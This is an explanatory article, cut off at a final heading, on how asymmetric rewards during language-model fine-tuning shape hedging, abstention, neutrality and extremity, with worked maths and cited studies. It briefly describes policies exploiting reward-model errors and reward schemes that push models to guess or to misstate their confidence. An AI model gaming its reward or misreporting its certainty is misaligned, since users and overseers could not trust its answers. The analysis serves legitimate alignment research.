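# How reward-model asymmetry shapes the extremity and hedging of language model outputs

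## How fine-tuning with a reward works, and what hedging and extremity mean

Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the language model InstructGPT wrote a paragraph on why nobody can accurately predict the outcome, although the plain answer is that the pumpkin bursts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) included the reply in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* as an example of a model hedging too much. They had built InstructGPT at OpenAI by adjusting GPT-3, a model trained to continue text from the internet, until its responses scored well under a numerical reward. Developers have since used some version of this process on most conversational models, and the shape of the reward affects how those models phrase things.

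A reward is asymmetric when a bad outcome lowers it by more than a comparably good outcome raises it, or the reverse. A reward that penalizes bad outcomes heavily sometimes pushes a model toward qualified answers, neutral answers or "I don't know", because a confident claim can turn out well or badly, while "it depends" rarely does either. Whether this happens depends on which responses risk a low score, and a training method that puts heavy weight on avoiding low rewards can still produce blunt text.

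### From demonstrations to a reward model

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. After its initial training, it is good at continuing documents but poor at answering people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only the initial training, continued with "George W." and then what looks like a fragment of web-page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, replied with a full sentence naming George W. Bush.

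Fine-tuning usually starts with people writing good responses to sample prompts. Training then raises the probability of those responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts and about 40 contractors for this step. A frozen copy of the resulting model serves as the reference model for the later steps.

Demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct text. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook. The next stage therefore collects comparisons. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

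Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models. A user had asked for the name of the South African president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the label records only which answer was preferred, not why. The annotator may have liked the name, the caveat or the fuller reply, and a reward model fitted to many such labels can end up rewarding any of them.

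The reward model is itself a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that returns a single number. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a preference to the scores of the two responses:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. One reason to model a preference as a probability is that the labels are noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

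In this formula, a gap in score measures how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much they would mind getting the worse one. Only gaps affect the predicted preferences, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt leaves them unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this also leaves unchanged the model that fine-tuning aims for. The zero point is a convention, which OpenAI's team set so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. A score of −3 is therefore not a punishment in itself. To describe two responses as a loss and a gain, we need a third response to compare them with, such as "I don't know".

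### The objective and its optimum

In the last stage, the model being trained, called the policy and written $\pi$, generates responses. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Early systems usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO). OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to score policies with up to 175 billion.

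A reward model only approximates its raters, and a policy that chases the score without limit drifts into text that exploits the errors. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ and over responses $y$ that the policy generates. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy gives more probability to text that the reference model would seldom produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Because the first term is an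 average, the objective is risk-neutral about reward. If two policies have the same KL divergence, one that always scores 5 does as well as one that scores 0 and 10 equally often.

This problem has an exact solution for each prompt:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. To prove that this policy is the best, we solve its formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and substitute that into the objective. The objective becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi =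 \pi^*$.

For two particular responses $a$ and $b$ the sum $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model answers a question without hedging 70% of the time and with a "probably" 30% of the time, and the reward model scores the "probably" version half a point higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means raters prefer the hedged version only about 62% of the time. The optimal policy hedges 41% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98.5% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

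$\beta$ is usually small, between 0.01 and 0.1 according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They calculate that if 80% of raters prefer one of two responses, and the reference model gives both equal probability, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ produces the preferred response 99.9999% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard result that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference model supports. Fine-tuning of this kind reweights what the reference model can already produce, so a response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the optimal policy.

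All of this describes the optimum over all possible policies. PPO approximates that optimum from a finite number of samples. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains toward the same optimum directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula is a good guide to the direction in which a reward pushes the policy, but a poorer one to how far a given training run moves it.

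### Rewards that a program computes

Some tasks can be scored without modeling human taste. A mathematical answer can be checked against the known result, and a code patch can be run against its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls such rewards verifiable because a program can determine them without a human or a second neural network. The simplest version gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the objective and its optimum stay the same and only the source of $r$ differs.

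Checkers also make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes comparing a final answer with a stored value as simple but brittle, because the program can fail to match a correct answer that the model wrote in a different format.

A learned reward model scores the whole response, so a caveat anywhere in it can change the score. A program that extracts the final answer ignores the text around it, so "the answer is probably 42" gets the same reward as "the answer is 42". Someone who writes such a program can choose to deduct points for a wrong answer and knows exactly how many. Any asymmetry in a learned reward model comes instead from the raters' choices and from how training fitted the model to them, so it has to be measured.

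### Hedging, abstention, neutrality and extremity

The question "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs?" can draw any of these replies:

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Yes, it costs some jobs." |
| Hedged | "It probably costs some jobs, but it depends on the size of the rise." |
| Abstention | "I don't know." |
| Neutral | "Some economists find job losses and others find almost none; both sides have studies behind them." |
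| Extreme | "Yes, every single rise is a catastrophe for employment." |

Hedging means giving an answer while weakening the commitment to it. The hedged reply in the table still tells the user something that could turn out false. Over-hedging means qualifying an answer more than the model's evidence or the question warrants, as in the pumpkin reply. Abstention means declining to answer. In one test, Ouyang and colleagues instructed the model to abstain by replying "I have no comment" whenever it was not certain of the correct answer. A neutral answer sets out the positions on a contested question without taking one. The pumpkin question isn't contested, so a survey of views on it would be a bad answer.

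Extremity is how close a response is to one end of a scale. One has to name the scale, because a response can be extreme on one and moderate on another. "I lean slightly toward abolishing the minimum wage" expresses an extreme opinion with low confidence, while "The effect on jobs is certainly small" expresses a moderate opinion with high confidence. Hedging makes a response less extreme in confidence but may not change the opinion.

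Researchers measure hedging in different ways. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses word lists, with hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" at one end of a confidence scale and boosters such as "clearly" and "definitely" at the other. In the pumpkin reply, the hedge list would pick up one "might" and one "likely" but miss the opening statement that "there is no way to accurately predict what will happen", which expresses most of the reply's uncertainty.

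Other studies give a grader written instructions. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a 1-to-5 scale that counts opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats, and gives the top score only to responses in which a reader struggles to find any position. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a 0-to-4 scale that gives credit for phrases like "it seems" and "it depends", but none for filler that puts no real limit on the claim. The neutral reply in the table would score near the top of the *Jagged Judges* scale because it consists of opposing views, but the word list would count no hedges in it. So a reported rise in "hedging" can be a rise in neutrality, depending on how hedging was measured.

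Even-handedness is closely related to neutrality. Anthropic tests its Claude models for even-handedness by giving them pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and looking for differences between the responses. A model could do well on this test without ever giving a neutral answer, by arguing equally well for whichever side the user requests.

### One answer and many answers

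Extremity is how far a single answer falls from the midpoint of a scale, while spread is how much a model's answers vary when people ask it the same question repeatedly. On a seven-point opinion scale with a midpoint of 4, a model that answers 4 every time has no spread and no extremity. A model that answers 1 half the time and 7 the other half also averages 4, but each of its answers is as extreme as the scale allows. The two models have the same average rating but differ in their average distance from the midpoint, which is 0 for the first and 3 for the second.

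Fine-tuned models often show very little spread in their answers. In an experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model answered each of 20 survey questions 50 times under each of five personas. For 57 of the 100 combinations of persona and question, all 50 answers were identical. That result does not show whether the repeated answers were moderate. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also concerns spread. It compares models' recommendations in 2,262 everyday situations with the choices of ten human annotators for each, and finds substantial gaps between the two distributions where the humans agreed least.

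Fine-tuning can change both how often a model takes a side and what position it takes. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one pole of a cultural-value scale, such as the one from collectivism to individualism. Each training question offered two actions, one for each pole. With more training or a weaker KL penalty, the models chose the favoured pole more uniformly. Because the questions had no middle option, this result concerns how often a model takes a side. The researchers also had a language model rate free-text answers on a seven-point scale. Those answers moved toward the trained pole too, which is a change in position.

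That experiment was designed so that the best-scoring response lay at one end of the scale. The formula for the optimum implies that if the reward had peaked in the middle, the same pressure would have repeatedly produced a moderate answer. A small $\beta$ concentrates responses around whatever scores best, and the reward, including any asymmetry in it, determines whether that is a blunt claim or a qualified one.

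The term "risk-averse" can likewise describe either a training objective or a model's preferences. A risk-averse training objective gives extra weight to low rewards, for instance by averaging over only the worst outcomes (conditional value at risk), but it need not produce a model that prefers safe bets. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have that preference about resources, so that they would take a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues trained models toward this disposition in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026).

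## Why an asymmetric reward can make a qualified answer the best one

An asymmetric reward favours a hedged answer only if the plain answer's score is uncertain given the text. Suppose a plain answer always scores −1 and a hedged one always scores −2. If every negative score is tripled, the plain answer still scores higher, at −3 against −6. Now suppose the plain answer is equally likely to score 2 or −1, while the hedged answer always scores 0.25. The same tripling lowers the plain answer's average from 0.5 to −0.5, so the hedged answer becomes the better one.

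Stretching or squeezing fixed scores without changing their order leaves the same response on top. It changes only the gaps between responses and so, under a KL penalty, how often the policy produces each one. With uncertain scores, the same stretching can change which response has the highest average. To put this in the earlier notation, write the reward as $R(x,y,\omega)$, where $\omega$ stands for everything that affects the score but that the prompt and the response leave open. Fine-tuning maximizes average reward, so the formula for the optimal policy still holds with

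$$\bar r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[R(x,y,\omega)\big]$$

in place of $r(x,y)$. The objective is still risk-neutral. A cautious text can therefore come out of training that has no aversion to risk at all, simply because the asymmetry lowers the average score of responses that can go wrong.

Often the uncertainty is about the truth. A program that compares an answer with a stored value is deterministic, but the model has no access to that value. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, represent this uncertainty as a probability distribution over graders with different answer keys. The model has the question and the possible responses, but no information about which of these graders will score them. Raters who all know the facts can also disagree about a response, so its score depends on who reads it. A learned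 reward model adds the possibility of error, since its score may not match what people would think of the response. Ordinary fine-tuning treats that score as correct, so possible errors don't make the policy more cautious unless the training method estimates them.

If a question comes up often enough in training, the model can learn its answer, so the question is no longer uncertain. The relevant probability below is therefore the share of right answers among questions the model cannot tell apart.

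### When answering beats abstaining

Take a program that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)\,p - \lambda .$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better exactly when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This confidence threshold, $t$, is 0.5 for a penalty $\lambda$ of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. Asymmetry moves the threshold, but abstention can be the best response even when the reward is symmetric around abstention, as it is with $\lambda = 1$. In that case, a model that is 40% sure should abstain because its confidence is below 0.5.

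Without a penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero and abstaining is never best. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the model might have about the answer. Every possible grader accepts at least one response that is not an abstention, and the number of responses is finite, so at least one of them has a positive probability of scoring 1, while an abstention always scores 0. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why the accuracy scores on most leaderboards reward guessing.

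The same arithmetic applies when raters disagree. Suppose 70% of raters give a one-sided answer 1 point, the other 30% give it $-\lambda$, and everyone gives a neutral answer 0. The one-sided answer averages 0.4 with $\lambda = 1$ and −0.2 with $\lambda = 3$, so the neutral answer scores higher under the heavier penalty. The example assumes that raters give neutral answers a middling score, which would need to be checked against real ratings.

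Only the relative sizes of the three rewards affect the threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that a penalty of $\lambda$ is equivalent to giving 1 for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error. If abstaining earns 75% credit, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows that multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number leaves the rule unchanged.

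With a KL penalty, the size of the rewards matters, because shrinking every gap between them by the same factor has the same effect as raising $\beta$. Suppose $p = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model answers and abstains equally often. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −3, answering is worth 0.2 more than abstaining on average, and the optimal policy answers 88% of the time. Dividing the gaps by four gives payoffs of 1, 0.75 and 0. The advantage falls to 0.05, and the policy answers 62% of the time.

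Some training algorithms also rescale rewards in a way that can cancel the effect of the penalty's size, $\lambda$. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. He et al. show that when a group has only two distinct rewards, the penalty's size doesn't change the rescaled values. If six of eight responses are right and two are wrong, each right one gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The penalty's size affects only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare in their training runs. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the penalty's effect.

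### Chow's reject rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out this threshold for pattern-recognition programs that can reject a case, for instance by passing it to a person, instead of labelling it. The rule, as Fumera, Roli and Giacinto state it in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), is to reject a case when the probability of its most likely label falls below a fixed threshold.

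*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in terms of costs. A classifier should abstain when the expected cost of the best available label exceeds the cost of abstaining. The payoffs above become costs if we measure how far each outcome falls short of a right answer, so abstaining costs 1 and a wrong answer costs $1+\lambda$. The expected cost of answering, $(1-p)(1+\lambda)$, exceeds 1 when $p$ is below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is the same threshold.

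*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case in which the penalty for rejecting is 0.2 times the penalty for an error. This corresponds to $\lambda = 4$, and the model should answer when its confidence is above 80%. The decision is the same at 88% confidence as at 96%. A model can therefore follow the rule with an imprecise estimate of its confidence, as long as the estimate falls on the correct side of the threshold.

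Instead of a penalty, a developer may prefer to set a maximum error rate or a minimum share of questions to answer. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which answers questions whose expected loss is below some cutoff and rejects those above it. The cutoff for a single question can be higher than the target for the average. Suppose the chance of error is spread evenly from 0 to 50% across questions, and the developer wants at most 10% errors among the answers given. The best strategy answers every question with a chance of error below 20%, because the easier questions bring the average down to 10%. For the same reason, a model that follows a confidence threshold of 0.8 should usually be right on more than 80% of the questions it answers.

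Chow's proof assumes that the program has the exact probabilities. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to answers that are right 70% of the time. With $\lambda = 3$ it answers and earns −0.2 on average, when abstaining would have earned 0. Changing a single threshold cannot fix every such error, because a model that is overconfident about dates and underconfident about chemistry needs a higher threshold for dates and a lower one for chemistry. Fumera and colleagues proved that separate thresholds for different classes can do at least as well as Chow's single one when the probability estimates are wrong. In their test on optical and radar images of farmland, separate thresholds gave a better trade-off between accuracy and rejection.

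Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, lists what a language model needs in order to follow a threshold stated in its prompt: abstention must be an available reply, the model must compare the threshold with a probability of being right, and its estimate of that probability must be usable. Training with a penalty avoids some of these requirements, because the rewards depend on how often the model is right and not on how sure it claims to be. Even so, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, describe the threshold as the rule for a calibrated agent. They trained separate models with different penalties, and the models differed in how they had learned to answer as well as in their cutoffs.

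### Adding a hedged answer

Scoring with three outcomes leaves no room for "it's probably 42", a limitation that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a grader gives a hedged answer less credit than a plain one when it is right, and a smaller penalty when it is wrong:

| Response | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | $-\lambda$ |
| Hedged | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 |

The hedged answer earns $0.6p - 0.5(1-p) = 1.1p - 0.5$ on average. That is better than abstaining when $p$ is above $0.5/1.1$, or about 0.45, and better than the plain answer when

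$$p < \frac{\lambda - 0.5}{\lambda - 0.1}.$$

Between these two values, hedging is the best of the three responses. The last two columns of the next table are for a model that is 80% likely to be right, whose hedged answer earns 0.38 on average. The hedged share assumes $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that produces plain and hedged answers equally often, and it excludes abstentions.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Threshold with no hedged option | Hedging is best for $p$ from | Plain answer's average at $p=0.8$ | Hedged share at $p=0.8$ |
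|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.86 | 0.2 | 86% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 to 0.96 | −1.0 | over 99.99% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. The hedged share depends heavily on $\beta$, however. With $\beta = 1$, raising the penalty from 1 to 3 increases the share only from 45% to 54%. The share also depends on the reference model. If that model gives nine plain answers for every hedged one, the hedged share at $\lambda = 3$ and $\beta = 0.1$ is 40% instead of 86%.

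At high penalties, hedged answers mostly replace abstentions. With $\lambda = 9$ and no hedged option, the model should say "I don't know" whenever it is less than 90% sure. If hedged answers are allowed, it should give a qualified answer from 45% upward. Grading hedges leniently can therefore get more information out of a model than allowing only plain answers and abstentions.

To see what the example depends on, let a hedged answer earn $h$ if right and lose $k$ if wrong, with $h$ below 1. Some range of $p$ exists in which hedging is best if and only if

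$$\frac{k}{h} < \lambda .$$

In other words, hedging can be best only if it reduces the loss by a larger proportion than it reduces the gain. With the payoffs above, $k/h$ is 0.83, so hedging is never best if the penalty is below 0.83. A program that checks only the final answer gives a hedged answer the same payoffs as a plain one, so $k/h$ equals $\lambda$ and the range in which hedging is best disappears. Raising the wrong-answer penalty in such a program can teach a model to say "I don't know", but gives it no incentive to say "probably".

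A learned reward model can score a claim with "probably" differently from a plain one, but training it on comparisons weakens the effect of a large penalty. Suppose raters know the truth and choose between the plain and hedged versions with Bradley-Terry probabilities, using the payoffs above as scores. Suppose also that 80% of the claims are true and the reward model cannot distinguish true claims from false ones. When a claim is true, the plain version scores 0.4 points higher and raters choose it 60% of the time. When a claim is false and $\lambda = 3$, the plain version scores 2.5 points lower and raters choose it 8% of the time. Overall, raters choose the plain version 49% of the time.

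Raising the penalty to 9 takes that figure only to 48%, because raters already reject false plain claims 92% of the time and can't reject them much more often. The reward model fitted to these choices scores the hedged version only 0.08 points above the plain one, although the hedged version's average payoff is 1.38 points higher. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy therefore hedges 70% of the time, but it would hedge almost always if the payoffs were used directly as the reward.

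### All-or-nothing and graded answers

Claims come in more than two strengths. Let $s$ run from 0, for no claim at all, to 1, for a flat assertion, and let a right claim earn $s$. If a wrong claim costs $\lambda s$, the average reward is

$$ps - \lambda(1-p)s = s\,\big[p - \lambda(1-p)\big].$$

The bracket does not depend on $s$, so the strongest claim is best when the bracket is positive, and saying nothing is best when it is negative. This is the threshold rule again, and no intermediate strength does better than both extremes.

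Now let the cost of a wrong claim be $\lambda s^2$, so that the first bit of commitment is cheap and the last bit expensive. The average reward is $ps - \lambda(1-p)s^2$. Setting its derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives

$$s = \frac{p}{2\lambda(1-p)},$$

with a cap at 1. At $p = 0.8$, raising the penalty from 3 to 5 takes the best strength under the linear cost from 1 to 0, because the threshold moves from 0.75 to 0.83 and passes the model's confidence. Under the curved cost, the same change takes the best strength from 0.67 to 0.4. The model goes from a fairly firm claim to a weaker one, and as long as $p$ is above zero it never falls completely silent.

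The difference comes from curvature, which is separate from asymmetry. A larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty for errors at every strength, but graded hedging requires the penalty for a wrong claim to rise faster than the reward for a right one as the claim gets stronger. If the penalty rises more slowly, for instance as $\lambda\sqrt{s}$, a weak false claim incurs nearly the same penalty as a strong one, and the best strength is again 1 or 0. A grader who deducts the full penalty for any false statement, however carefully qualified, is an extreme case. The payoffs in the earlier table favour hedging because the penalty rises faster than the reward. With $\lambda = 3$, a penalty proportional to the hedged answer's gain of 0.6 would be 1.8, but the table's penalty is only 0.5.

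A KL penalty softens the all-or-nothing result. Suppose the reference model produces every strength equally often, and $\beta = 0.1$. At $p = 0.8$ under the linear cost, raising the penalty for a wrong claim from 3 to 5 lowers the average strength from 0.66 to 0.34, whereas without the KL penalty it would fall from 1 to 0. Each policy mixes strong and weak claims and leans toward one end. The average over many answers could look like moderate hedging, although an intermediate strength is never the best response to any single question.

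### Reporting a confidence

A model can also state its confidence as a number, and a grader can score that number. The logarithmic score gives $\log q$ to a model that reports confidence $q$ in an answer that turns out right, and $\log(1-q)$ if it turns out wrong. Both are negative, and a report of 99% on a wrong answer scores very badly. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best expected score comes from reporting the actual probability. If the grader multiplies the score for wrong answers by $\lambda$, the expected score becomes

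$$p\log q + \lambda(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

Its derivative is zero where $p/q = \lambda(1-p)/(1-q)$, which gives

$$q = \frac{p}{p + \lambda(1-p)}.$$

Equivalently, the odds in the best report are the odds of being right divided by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 4$, a model that is 80% likely to be right has odds of 4 to 1 and should report 50%. One that is 95% likely to be right should report 83%. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best report overstates the probability instead. With $\lambda = 0.25$, a model that is 80% likely to be right should report 94%.

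The same distortion occurs with scores that don't use a logarithm, such as the Brier score, which uses squared differences. Gneiting (2009) shows in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that if the best forecast under a score is the mean of the outcome $Y$, multiplying the score by a weight $w(Y)$ changes the best forecast to $\mathbb{E}[Y w(Y)]/\mathbb{E}[w(Y)]$. Setting $Y$ to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with weights of 1 and $\lambda$, gives the formula for $q$ again.

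This hedging is miscalibrated by design, since answers reported at 50% turn out right 80% of the time. But anyone who knows $\lambda$ can multiply the reported odds by it to recover the original probability, whereas "I don't know" shows only that $p$ was below the threshold. The model should report more than 50% when $p$ is above that threshold, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and less than 50% when $p$ is below it. Moon notes more generally that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores. Each threshold score evaluates a yes-or-no decision at one value of $t$, and combining the scores for many values of $t$ produces a graded report.

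The distortion lowers confidence everywhere, including below 50%. With $\lambda = 4$, a model that is 50% likely to be right should report 20%. If the question is whether a claim is true, this moves the report from an honest 50%, the middle of the scale, to fairly strong doubt.

### Estimates on a numerical scale

A numerical answer can be too high or too low, and an asymmetric reward can penalize overestimates more than underestimates. Kalai and colleagues mention the capacity sign in an elevator, where overstating the limit is dangerous. Suppose a model has only enough information to place the capacity between 600 and 1,000 kilograms, with every value equally likely, and the reward penalizes each kilogram too high $\lambda$ times as much as each kilogram too low.

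Raising the estimate by a kilogram costs $\lambda$ more if the true value lies below the estimate and saves 1 if it lies above. The best estimate balances the two. If $F$ is the probability that the true value lies below it, then $\lambda F = 1 - F$, so

$$F = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

The best answer is therefore a quantile of the model's beliefs. With $\lambda = 1$ it is the median, 800 kilograms. With $\lambda = 3$ it is the 25th percentile, 700 kilograms, and with $\lambda = 9$ it is the 10th percentile, 640 kilograms. Gneiting traces this result to textbooks of the 1960s.

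None of these answers is hedged, including "The limit is 640 kilograms", which lies close to one end of the plausible range. The shift toward that end is a safety margin. Yamaguchi, Yamaguchi and Nishii (2019), in *Minimizing the expected value of the asymmetric loss*, work out its size for predictions from a linear model. The best prediction is the ordinary one plus a constant that depends on the distribution of the errors and the shape of the loss.

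In the elevator example, the margin is smaller if the penalty grows with the square of the error. The best estimate is then an expectile, the counterpart of a quantile for squared errors, as *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) explains in its account of asymmetric losses. With $\lambda = 9$, the best estimate rises from 640 to 700 kilograms, still below the middle.

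Gneiting gives a more drastic example of a score that rewards an extreme answer. He simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician, who knew the process and predicted its true mean each day, with a pessimist, who predicted 0.05 every day. The score was absolute percentage error, which divides the size of the error by the actual price, so overestimating a tiny price brings a very large penalty. The pessimist's average error was about one eighteenth of the statistician's. The best strategy under this score was to predict a value as close to zero as possible.

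Divided raters and a penalty that grows with the square of the error are enough to produce a neutral answer, even when the penalty is the same in both directions. Suppose half of all raters want an answer of 1 on a seven-point opinion scale and the other half want 7. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) lists the best single estimate under each common way of penalizing errors. If every error carries the same penalty, the best estimate is the most common value, so 1 and 7 are equally good and 4 matches no rater's preference. If the penalty grows in proportion to the error, the best estimate is the median, and every answer from 1 to 7 does equally well. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, the best estimate is the mean, which is 4. Making this squared penalty nine times as large for answers that are too high moves the best answer from 4 to 1.6.

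## What human raters and reward models prefer: hedged or confident answers

In the examples so far, hedging helped because wrong answers were penalized less when they included a "probably". A learned reward model does not necessarily score answers that way, because it reflects its raters' choices, and they may have liked caveats, disliked them or overlooked them. The early evidence conflicts. OpenAI's InstructGPT hedged too much after training on human comparisons, yet two years later researchers reported that models from three companies rarely expressed doubt unless prompted to.

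### Over-hedging in InstructGPT

When a question had a fairly clear answer, InstructGPT sometimes replied that there was no single answer and listed several possibilities, as it did with the cannonball and the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their rating instructions were the cause. They had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, the willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. Contractors may therefore have ranked hedged responses higher, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

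OpenAI's team did not test this conjecture with an experiment. They could, for example, have trained a second reward model on rankings from contractors who had not received the instruction. The same group of contractors wrote the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, so the model could have picked up the habit before reinforcement learning began. If the conjecture is right, though, raters with other instructions or tastes could push a model the opposite way.

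### A bias against doubt in preference data

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, accessed in 2023. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to each model with 49 different prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries. With one prompt, they asked only the question. With the others, they also asked for step-by-step reasoning, a statement of certainty, or both. They then searched the answers for 76 "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain", and 105 "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure".

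With the simple prompt, 5% of answers contained any such expression. That rose to 16% when the prompt asked for reasoning and 65% when it asked for a statement of certainty. Across the 48 longer prompts, 20% of answers contained a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The expressions were therefore an informative but unreliable guide to whether an answer was right.

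To find out where the confidence came from, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. Versions without reinforcement learning from human feedback used more weakeners than strengtheners, while versions with it used more strengtheners. Supervised fine-tuning may also contribute. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counted both kinds of expression in four supervised fine-tuning datasets and found more strengtheners than weakeners in all except Tülu 3.

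Zhou and colleagues then looked at four public comparison datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. Weakeners, which express uncertainty, appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, texts with weakeners won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners, which express certainty. Texts with strengtheners also did slightly worse than plain texts, so the raters disliked hedging without favoring expressions of certainty.

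These differences are small, and raters' dislike of hedged wording is only one possible cause, because the texts in each pair also differ in many other ways. In the multiple-choice test, answers with weakeners were wrong more often than answers with strengtheners. If the same is true of the texts in the preference data, raters who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected hedged texts more often.

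The team also tested the reward model itself, scoring responses to 183 questions about capital cities built from 30 stock phrases such as "I think it's". Plain phrases averaged 4.03 points, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.9-point gap between plain phrases and weakeners means raters would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time. The human preference was far milder. Even if "9% less often" means a split of 54.5% to 45.5%, the corresponding gap is only 0.18 points. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because the stock-phrase responses differed in little besides how much doubt they expressed.

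Still, a gap of 0.18 would be enough to change a model's style. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that hedges half the time, the optimal policy hedges 14% of the time.

### How reward models score doubt

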